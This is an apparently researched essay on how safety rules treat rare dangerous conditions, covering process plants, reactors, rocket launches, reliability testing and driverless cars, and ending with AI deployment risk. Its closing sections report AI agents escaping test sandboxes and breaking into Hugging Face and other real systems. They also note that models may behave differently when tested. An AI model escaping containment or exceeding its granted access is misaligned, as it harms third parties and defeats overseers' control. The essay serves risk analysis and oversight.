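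Plant engineers do this calculation in reverse. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that they start with the accident rate they can tolerate and the rate of demands, then work out the failure probability they need. If a plant can tolerate one accident in 10,000 years, a safety system with one demand in ten years may fail on 1 demand in 1,000. With one demand in 100 years, it may fail on 1 in 100, which lowers the required safety integrity level by one. This is full discounting with no cap, so at one demand in 10,000 years the plant could do without the system.

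The limit per demand is a conditional rate, like EASA's limit on the excess-deviation alert, so a system that fails on 1 demand in 500 is SIL 2 whether demands come once a year or once a century. Engineers apply the discount for rare demands earlier, when they decide which level the plant needs.

When a safety system is in continuous use, its accident rate can't be estimated as lower than its failure rate on the grounds that the system is rarely needed. For example, if a controller constantly keeps a reaction from running away, an accident can follow as soon as the controller fails, so the accident rate is the failure rate.

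The modes are separated because a breakdown causes an accident only if a demand arrives before the fault is repaired, which is less likely when demands are rare. If a system is tested once a year and has a low rate of dangerous breakdowns, each breakdown puts it out of action for half a year on average before the next test reveals the fault. Multiplying that half year by a rate of one demand in ten years gives about one accident for every 20 breakdowns. With two demands a year, the result is one accident per breakdown. With ten, it is five, which is impossible if the first accident reveals the fault and someone repairs it. Once demands are that frequent, safety can no longer depend on their being rare, so the failure rate itself has to be low enough.

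Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High Demand Or Continuous Mode Of Operation?* quotes a version of the IEC definition with the same threshold. A system counted as low-demand only if it faced no more than one demand a year and no more than two demands per test. A system tested every four years therefore qualified only if demands came at most once every two years.

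The discount isn't valid if one faulty pressure sensor both lets the pressure rise and gives the protective system a normal reading. The same problem arises with the airspeed display that also silences the stall warning.

### Reactors with equipment out of service

A nuclear reactor is more dangerous on days when some of its safety equipment is under repair. Its core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage the fuel, is usually averaged over the whole year, including those days. In *Regulatory Guide 1.174* (2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this average to judge permanent changes to a plant. The NRC will generally consider a change that adds between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 per year. It normally does not accept larger increases.

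If only the average counted, a plant could be very dangerous for a few hours as long as it was safe for the rest of the year. Operators therefore also calculate the risk of each temporary configuration, meaning the set of equipment out of service at one time. They subtract the plant's normal core-damage frequency from the frequency in that configuration and multiply the difference by how long the configuration lasts.

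Suppose a plant's normal frequency is 2 in 100,000 per year, and it is considering two maintenance jobs:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Core-damage frequency during the job | 1 in 2,000 per year | 1 in 100 per year |
| Duration | 1 week | 8 hours |
| Added probability of core damage | About 9 in a million | About 9 in a million |

Either job would raise that year's probability of core damage from about 20 to 29 in a million.

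*NUMARC 93-01* (2018), the guideline that US nuclear plants use to comply with the NRC's maintenance rule, sets thresholds for both the added probability and the frequency during the job. Operators shouldn't normally choose a configuration that adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the probability. If it adds between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, as both jobs do, they should take steps to manage the risk, such as postponing other work. They should also think carefully before choosing a configuration in which the frequency exceeds 1 in 1,000 per year, however briefly. Job 2's frequency is ten times this threshold.

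For ordinary maintenance, that last threshold is a warning. But under another industry guideline, *NEI 06-09* (2012), plants that have the NRC's permission to calculate their own repair deadlines may not voluntarily enter a configuration above 1 in 1,000 per year. If a breakdown puts them in one, they have to act to reduce the risk.

Unlike carmakers and aircraft manufacturers, operators usually know which equipment is out of service and can often choose when to do the work. They can refuse to start Job 2, whereas fog can arrive before an aircraft's altimeter is repaired.

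### Assuming that the rocket fails

In launch safety, regulators take the failure itself as the assumed condition. The FAA licenses commercial launches in the United States, and in March 2026 it announced that all launch and reentry licensing would now fall under one set of rules, Part 450 (FAA, 2026). *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* (eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, as of August 2026) requires an operator to satisfy several limits at once.

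Collective risk, the expected number of casualties (deaths and serious injuries) among the public, may not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch. The operator multiplies the probability of each kind of failure by the casualties it would cause, so a more reliable rocket may fly over more people. The risk to any individual member of the public may not exceed 1 in a million per launch.

The operator must separately protect people against "high consequence events". One way is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure, in any significant period of the flight, would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties. This calculation assumes that the failure happens, so a low probability of failure does not reduce the figure.

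For example, suppose a rocket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking up while it passes over a town, and a break-up there would cause 0.05 casualties on average. The expected number of casualties is 5 in 100,000, half of the collective limit, but the conditional figure of 0.05 is 50 times its limit. Making the rocket ten times more reliable would cut the expected casualties to 5 in a million but leave the conditional figure at 0.05, so the operator would have to change the route or find another way to comply.

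The FAA offers two other ways in the same clause. An operator can use flight abort, in which a safety system ends the flight, for instance by destroying the rocket before it strays over a populated area. The safety system must meet stricter requirements when the possible consequences are worse, with the dividing line at 1 in 100 conditional casualties. The operator in the example above would have to meet the stricter requirements. Alternatively, the operator can persuade the FAA that the vehicle has shown enough reliability in past flights, given the consequences of a failure in that phase. This third way takes into account how rarely the vehicle fails, but only if the FAA accepts its flight record. An operator can also propose a different approach if it is equally safe, and the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) has advice on how to do so.

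Wilde (2019), an FAA engineer, presented the conditional figures as a way to decide when a rocket needs a flight safety system. In its presentation *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), the FAA also gave a reason to be particularly concerned about large accidents, noting that society is often less tolerant of one event with ten casualties than of ten events with one casualty each.

The conditional limit only partly reflects this, because it averages over where the debris might land. A failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring one person scores the same as one with a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring 100 people. The rarity of the failure no longer lowers the score, but the rarity of debris hitting a crowd still does.

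Operators have complained about the rule. SpARC450, a report by a committee that advises the FAA on launch licensing, says the three options can work well for rockets launched vertically. But for vehicles returning from orbit, it calls the conditional calculation "virtually impossible", because the operator has to examine every area of land where debris could fall. It also calls the limit extremely low compared with what normal flight over land involves. Some of these vehicles can't use flight abort without endangering their mission. As a result, operators routinely ask for waivers or approval of alternatives.

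The committee wants the FAA to replace the conditional limit with a requirement that high consequence events be "extremely remote", or that operators take measures in proportion to the size of the event. It would move the existing options into guidance. The change would ease the problem for reentry, and a rule that needs frequent exceptions is a poor guide to what the FAA will accept. But an operator could then comply by arguing that a disastrous failure is very unlikely. The present limit avoids relying on an estimate of that probability, which for a new vehicle with few flights would be the weakest number in the application.

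### From full discount to none

The last column compares these rules by showing how much higher a failure rate each one allows in a dangerous condition when that condition becomes 100 times rarer.

| Treatment of rarity | Example | Change in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full discount | Protective system in a process plant, with demands falling from once a year to once a century | 100 times looser |
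| Discount in steps | Car hazard moving from 50% of driving time to 0.5% | 10 times looser for hardware failures, with less demanding development |
| Discount with a cap | Aircraft with a hidden fault, whose probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10 times looser, after which the cap applies |
| Discount with a cap | Reactor configuration shortened from a week to less than two hours | About twice as loose, after which the cap applies |
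| No discount | Automatic landing in fog | No change |

Rockets need more than one row in the table because two limits can apply. The collective limit takes full account of how rare failure is, while the conditional limit leaves rarity out. An operator that relies on the conditional limit has to satisfy both.

A limit with a full discount for rarity can still be strict. A plant with such a limit that is allowed only one accident in a million years may end up with a better protective system than a plant with a loose limit and no discount. The categories describe only how a limit changes with rarity, so the tolerable accident rate has to be set separately.

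To reduce exposure, a condition also has to be rare over time for the people at risk. If a process plant has a demand once every ten years, the people who live nearby benefit from the nine years without one. Carmakers can likewise take into account how seldom a given car is on snow, but not how few cars have a lane-keeping system, because the cars without it don't reduce the risk to people in the cars that have it.

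## How much testing shows a low rate in a rare condition?

Whether or not a rule discounts for exposure, the manufacturer must show that the system meets a conditional failure rate. In the fog example, full discounting allowed a crash on 1 in 100,000 foggy landings. To support that rate by testing alone, the manufacturer needs about 300,000 foggy landings without a crash. This figure comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three: if there are no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate is unlikely to be higher than about 3/n.

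### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

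p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper confidence bound. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test, so it may not be 95%. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

Each failure during the test raises the upper bound on the failure rate, to about 4.7/n with one failure in n trials and about 6.3/n with two. A tester who wants to allow for one crash and still support a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 has to plan for about 474,000 foggy landings.

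The test also rejects many systems that meet the limit. An altimeter that causes a crash on exactly 1 in 100,000 foggy landings has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 of them without a crash. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 6 million, nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

### Producing the condition or waiting for it

If 1 landing in 10,000 is in thick fog, a manufacturer that waits for fog will need 3 billion landings in normal service to collect 300,000 foggy ones. Without discounting for the rarity of fog, the failure rate in fog has to be one in a billion. Showing that takes 3 billion foggy landings, or 30 trillion landings in normal service.

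| Exposure | Trials in the condition, with full discounting | Ordinary operations, if the tester waits | Trials in the condition, without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30 million | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 | 3 billion | 3 billion |

The third column is the same in every row because a rarer condition allows a higher conditional rate but takes longer to turn up, and the two effects cancel out. The manufacturer could have used the same 3 billion landings to support an overall rate of one in a billion without recording the weather. Discounting for exposure therefore saves testing only if the manufacturer can produce the condition on purpose, for instance in a simulator or by flying to foggy airports.

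The smaller test relies on the exposure figure. Suppose fog is actually present at 1 landing in 100. The 300,000 clean landings still support a conditional rate of 1 in 100,000, but the overall rate could be as high as 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. The test results would not reveal the mistake, because every test landing was in fog.

The mistake is easy to find by counting foggy landings, which takes far fewer flights than counting crashes in fog. Among 1,000 ordinary landings, about ten would be in fog if the exposure were 1 in 100, and probably none if it were 1 in 10,000. But the count applies only to the airports where the manufacturer made it, and an airline can fly the aircraft somewhere foggier.

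### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot establish the failure rates that regulators want for the most critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what someone should believe after watching a program run for a time t₀ without failing. They start with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. For that observer, the chance that the program runs for a further time t without failing is

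t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of running another 10 hours without one, a 50% chance of running another 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of running another million. For a 50% chance of running another billion hours without a failure, it must already have run a billion hours without one, which is about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers know something before the test, but find that this other evidence is seldom strong enough. If a company's development method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all n of its past projects, and the observer had no opinion of the method beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is about 92%, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next program isn't reliable enough. A mathematical proof that the program meets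 its specification can contain an error, and the specification may not match the real world. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

Having separate teams write two versions of the program helps less than it seems to. Experiments found that such versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make the other fail. A rare condition could easily be hard for both.

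Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem either. In data from a command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

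Butler and Finelli (1993) reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which gives it a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. They note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

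They also tried extrapolating from the bugs that testers had already removed. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. They consider this unrealistic for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second.

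The exception is more relevant now than it was in 1993 because computing is cheaper. If a computer can simulate a foggy landing in one second, a thousand computers can simulate 3 billion of them in 35 days. That is enough trials, but the simulator also has to be right about extremely rare events. Suppose it leaves out a kind of glare that causes a crash once in 10 million foggy landings. All 3 billion simulated landings could finish without a crash, even though the true crash rate would be a hundred times too high.

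One way around the problem is to require less reliability from each system. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear guideline under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 failure-free demands support that figure, and the plant gets the rest of its safety from separate protective systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, SIL 4, with the caveat that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Showing the minimum reliability for SIL 4 takes 30,000 failure-free demands for a protective system that is seldom needed, but 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years, for a system in continuous use.

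### Miles on the road

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

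Those miles would show only that the rate is probably no higher than the human one. To estimate a rate of that size to within 20%, the same hundred cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common, so a few million miles can be enough to support an upper limit on their rates.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, because Kalra and Paddock derived it from the exact formula for a run without failures.

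Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven about that far. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report from Tucson, describes a death in September 2025. A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and was struck by another car whose driver fled. With no deaths, the 95% upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate in 2013. Counting that one death raises the bound to about 1.7. A tester has to decide before counting whether such a crash is a failure of the system.

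The comparison with human drivers is also loose, because the Waymo figures come from city streets and the human rate covers all American roads. Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

Fifty million miles were enough to find a large difference in injury crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, the research institute of American car insurers, reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers in the same places. The rate for crashes of all kinds was 68% lower overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Even for common events, there can be little evidence about a single city.

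The evidence is even weaker for deaths in a rare condition. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, and 1% of those miles are on snow. That is only 2.75 million miles on snow, so the upper bound on the death rate there is 109 per 100 million miles, a hundred times the bound for driving as a whole. The cars could be far more dangerous than human drivers on snow and still have a good chance of producing this record.

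### Counting what engineers already know

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers learned before the road test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu, Strigini and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to include this knowledge.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors could justify a complete prior, so in the conservative version the assessor makes only a limited claim, such as "I am 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". Many priors fit that claim, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence after the test.

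When the test is clean, the worst case has only two possibilities. Either the car just meets the engineers' goal, a failure rate of ε, or it is just worse than the rate p that the assessor wants to claim. Every clean mile is slightly more likely if the car is good, so after n miles

odds that the car is good = starting odds × e^(n(p − ε))

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε to a hundredth of that. An assessor who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. The test has to slightly more than double the odds, which takes 69 million clean miles instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million clean miles.

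The result is sensitive to the starting confidence, which comes from engineering judgement. Raising it from 90% to 94% cuts the required distance from 69 million miles to about 18 million, and at 95% the assessor wouldn't need a road test.

The same formula applies to the altimeter. If the engineers are 90% confident that its conditional rate in fog is no worse than 1 in 10 million, they need about 75,000 clean foggy landings to support a rate of 1 in 100,000, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. To support a conditional rate of 1 in a billion, with the same confidence that the true rate is at least 100 times lower, they need about 750 million landings instead of 3 billion, and 750 million is still too many to carry out.

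Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can check by conventional methods. This argument is reasonable for dangers that the subsystem can detect, but weaker in fog or low sun, when its sensors may not work well. If the confidence comes instead from a record of past projects, the formula in Littlewood and Strigini requires eight successes in eight projects to reach 90%, and someone would have to know that each product met its goal.

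### Testing a rare condition more often than it occurs

A tester can avoid waiting for fog by running far more foggy trials than real life would produce and then correcting for it. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each trial gets a weight, the probability of its conditions in real operation divided by their probability in the test:

estimated overall rate = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ) / n

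Here w is a trial's weight, and f is 1 if the trial failed and 0 if it didn't.

One tester of Wiesbrock's image classifier found mistakes on 15 of 100 dogs and 45 of 900 cats. Dogs make up about 43% of Germany's cats and dogs but 10% of the test, so each mistake on a dog counts about 4.3 times and each mistake on a cat about 0.63 times. The weighted total is about 93 mistakes in 1,000, or 9.3%, the correct rate for Germany. The other tester, who used mostly dogs, would get the same answer.

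Now suppose that a manufacturer simulates 20,000 landings, half of them in fog:

| | Fog | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real landings | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Share of simulated landings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.0002 | 1.9998 |
| Simulated crashes | 5 | 0 |
| Weighted crashes | 0.001 | 0 |

Dividing 0.001 by 20,000 gives an estimated overall rate of 5 in 100 million. If the manufacturer tested with fog at its natural frequency, it would need about 100 million landings to see five crashes. Engineers can use the same method within fog, for example by simulating the strongest winds more often than they occur.

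This estimate is weakest in the column for clear weather. Ten thousand landings there without a crash support an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which is 6,000 times the estimate. A single crash in clear weather would add 1 in 10,000 to the estimate, and the five crashes in fog would then hardly affect it. Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by concentrating them where engineers already expect failures. Here the manufacturer has assumed that the danger is in fog and hasn't looked hard for it elsewhere. If the altimeter also fails over wet grass in clear weather, and the simulations include little wet grass, the estimate will be far too low and the data won't show it.

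An inaccurate simulator causes a different error, which the weights can't correct. If simulated fog is thinner or more even than real fog, and the altimeter causes ten times as many crashes in real fog, the estimate is too low by a factor of ten. Some AI models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

If the exposure figure is wrong, the weights are wrong too. If fog occurs in 1 landing in 100, each crash in fog should have counted 100 times as much, and the overall rate is 5 in a million. This error is easy to fix once someone notices that the exposure has changed, because the manufacturer can keep the simulated landings and recalculate the weights.

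### A probability for every condition

To calculate weights for more than one or two conditions, testers need a model of how often each combination of conditions occurs. Wiesbrock proposes a way to build this model for AI systems such as the obstacle detectors in driverless trains. Testers begin with an ontology, a structured list of everything the system may encounter, such as weather, tracks, signals and people, with their properties and relations. They then attach probabilities to create what Wiesbrock calls a probabilistically extended ontology.

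The exposure for each condition doesn't determine how often a dangerous combination occurs, because conditions can depend on each other. Fog might be present at 1 landing in 10,000 and a strong crosswind at 1 in 100. If the two are unrelated, they coincide at 1 landing in a million. If strong winds always blow the fog away, they never coincide. If this kind of fog always arrives with a strong crosswind, they coincide at 1 landing in 10,000.

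A conventional model handles this with tables that give the probability of each condition for every combination of the conditions it depends on. Wiesbrock considers such tables unmanageable for something as complicated as a railway line. In the proposed method, testers specify how common each condition is by itself and describe the dependencies with simple functions. An algorithm calculates the full set of probabilities from these. When testers add a condition, the algorithm recalculates everything else.

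Testers can use the model to draw representative test cases, decide how many they need for a given target, and reweight old results for a new market. They can also compare the training data with the model to see whether a condition has too few examples. Wiesbrock wants testers to do this independently of the developers, treating the system as a black box.

Representative test cases are right for estimating an average, but few of them would be in thick fog. A tester interested in fog would have to use the model to oversample it, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The model's assumptions are also explicit, so a regulator can dispute a particular probability. But the model can't provide a probability for a condition that nobody has thought to list, and a function that describes a dependency in ordinary weather may be wrong in extreme weather, where there are few data to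 check it.

### Growing a fleet in stages

If testing can't show a low failure rate beforehand, developers can start with a few vehicles and add more as evidence accumulates. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, notes that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and that widespread deployment "will be the true test". Deciding how fast to expand is difficult because the people on the road bear the risk during the test.

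Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose a way to calculate how much further the fleet can operate with, say, a 95% chance of no mishap. They don't try to show that the failure rate is below some tiny number.

The calculation starts from the probability that the system has no dangerous fault and so will never cause a mishap. If it does have one, the method assumes the worst possible rate, at which the fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. The result is a multiple of past operation:

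| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation allowed, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |
| Just under 95% | 100 |

For example, five vehicles that run for two years without a mishap accumulate 120 vehicle-months. With an initial confidence of 92%, this record supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation. That is ten more years for five vehicles, but if a factory adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months. The horizon moves further away as long as the fleet has no mishaps.

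This is a more modest claim than an aviation limit. A 5% chance of a mishap in 600 vehicle-months is about one mishap per 12,000 vehicle-months. Even if the vehicles run day and night, that is about one per 9 million hours, over 100 times the aviation limit of one per billion hours.

The method works only if the vehicle and the way people use it stay the same, or the developer shows that any change made it safer. Past operation must also include the same mix of conditions as future operation, so a summer of driving can't support a claim about winter. And there must be no mishap, because a single one disproves the assumption that the system has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think these requirements can be met for a crane in a factory or a truck in a mine. For a car on public roads, with frequent software updates and changing traffic, they recommend the method only for early operation.

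For that early period, they replace a failure rate of zero with one too low to matter over the distance driven. In their example, a developer is 80% confident that its car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident in the next stretch of driving. That stretch can be up to three times as long as the distance already driven. If the developer runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, it accumulates 13 vehicle-months. It can then drive 39 more, which would take nine cars just over four months. The approximation is good for about the first 100 vehicle-months, if each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month.

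A rare condition can easily become more common, which breaks the requirement that the mix of conditions stay the same. If 1 landing in 10,000 is in thick fog, a fleet that has made 10,000 landings has made about one in fog, and there is a 37% chance that it has made none. With an initial confidence of 92%, the clean record supports 50,000 more landings, of which about five would be in fog. But if the airline sends the aircraft to an airport where 1 landing in 100 is foggy, about 500 of those 50,000 landings will be in fog, and the record contains almost no evidence about them.

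The developer can avoid this by keeping a separate count for each condition that might be dangerous. If the aircraft has made 100 foggy landings without a crash, and the engineers are 92% confident that it has no dangerous fault in fog, the method supports 500 more foggy landings, regardless of how many landings the fleet has made in clear weather. The developer would then have to control how many aircraft go to foggy airports, as well as the size of the fleet.

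## May AI developers discount danger confined to few deployments?

An AI developer might discount danger in rare deployments, much as an aircraft maker might discount danger in fog. Suppose a model sometimes shuts down a hospital's computer systems, which could kill patients. It can do this only where a customer has given it access to a hospital network, and very few have. The developer might then accept a fairly high failure rate in those hospitals because the average failure rate over all deployments is tiny.

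The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The dangerous behaviour requires particular tools, access or users.
2. Few deployments have them.
3. The developer knows how few, and the share is stable.
4. Whether a deployment has them is independent of the behaviour.
5. The harm from each failure has an upper limit.
6. So the overall rate of harm is acceptably low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the maker of the Claude models assesses catastrophic risks, contains two claims that resemble parts of the argument for discounting danger confined to few deployments. Anthropic claims that the expected harm from undiscovered severe misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts is low. It also claims that customers' use is less likely to lead to catastrophe than use inside the company. It lists as a limitation that such context-specific misbehaviour may be harder to find, and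 more harmful, than it expects.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses this part of the report for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's own text. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

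An earlier pilot report from Anthropic (2025) was closer to a specific-risk analysis. It concentrated on use inside Anthropic or a major government, where the company thought a model was likely to have the most powerful access. Anthropic found strong evidence against harms that would require long, reliable work without detection, but weaker evidence against harms that require only a single action, as in the hospital example, where one command is enough.

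### A billion sessions a day

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 1 billion |
| Share of sessions with access to a hospital network | 1 in a million |
| Sessions with access | 1,000 per day |
| Conditional failure rate | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hospital shutdowns | 1 per day |
| Overall failure rate | 1 in a billion per session |

The overall rate is the same number that aviation allows for a catastrophic failure condition, yet the model shuts down a hospital's systems once a day on average because it is used so much more. The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners described earlier flies 90 million hours in 30 years, while the model runs 11 times that many sessions in a day.

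At the aviation limit, a single failure condition had about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet. For the model to have the same chance of one shutdown in a year, its overall rate would have to be about 1 in 4 trillion per session. Even with full discounting, its conditional rate in hospitals could not exceed about 1 in 4 million. British regulators reached one in a billion by starting from the total number of accidents they would accept, so an AI developer would have to redo that calculation for its own volume of use instead of copying the result.

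The average also hides who bears the risk. Suppose the 1,000 sessions take place at ten hospitals, with 100 a day at each:

| Where the failures are counted | Result |
|---|---|
| All sessions | 1 shutdown per billion sessions |
| Sessions with access to a hospital network | 1 shutdown per 1,000 sessions |
| Each of the ten hospitals | 1 shutdown every ten days |
| Every other deployment | None |

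A hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs to know to expect about 36 shutdowns a year. The figure of one in a billion would be almost useless for that decision.

Suppose the developer doubles its business by selling chatbots to online shops. With 2 billion sessions a day, the overall rate falls to 1 in 2 billion, but each hospital still has a shutdown every ten days. A developer could therefore meet a limit on the overall rate by adding customers whose uses are harmless. ISO prevents this for cars by requiring manufacturers to assume that every vehicle has the equipment they are assessing.

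The developer could fairly allow for a condition being rare over time at one hospital, as with demands on a process plant. For example, the hospital's network connection might be live on only one day a month. The developer can also still use the overall rate to decide which of two faults to fix first, but that doesn't justify leaving the rate in hospitals without a limit.

### What the model can reach

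A harm often requires particular access. A model that can only return text to a shopping website can't send commands to a hospital. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) therefore proposes that approval should cover a "configured system", meaning the model together with its tools, permissions, data, safeguards and surroundings. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic likewise treats the likelihood of harm as dependent on how people use models.

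A model may end up with more access than the customer granted it. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, contrast AI systems with power grids, which engineers can analyse by combining the failure rates of generators, lines and breakers. An AI model has no such parts, and it may itself find and exploit ways to fail that its designers didn't anticipate. They conclude that standard calculations of the mean time between failures are insufficient, and recommend estimating likelihoods only to within broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

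In 2026, two developers found that models had reached real systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated.

### Two cases of failed isolation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, and kept them in sandboxes, virtual computers that were meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

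OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but agents first reached the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. One of OpenAI's teams noticed disallowed internet access around that time, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's security alert came three days later.

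OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that this was false.

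In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed it because Anthropic left out a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access. So after wrongly believing that its tests were isolated, the company also failed to identify all the tests that were not. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported a further incident from its own tests of one of the models, Claude Mythos 5.

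The two companies made different mistakes. Anthropic's resembles a latent failure in an aircraft, because someone left a connection open and nobody found it for about six months. A network inspection could have revealed it before any model ran. At OpenAI, the agents escaped the sandbox by using weaknesses that the company didn't know about, so an inspection could have found nothing wrong with the sandbox just before they escaped.

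### Are tests a fair guide to ordinary use?

A developer can object that the conditions were unusual. Both companies had switched off safeguards that protect their public products, and the models had instructions to attack something. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic considers the behaviour "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

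Anthropic has some evidence for the premise that the behaviour depends on particular conditions. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. But the transcripts came from the company's own tests, training and similar work, so they are weaker evidence about what happens at customers' sites.

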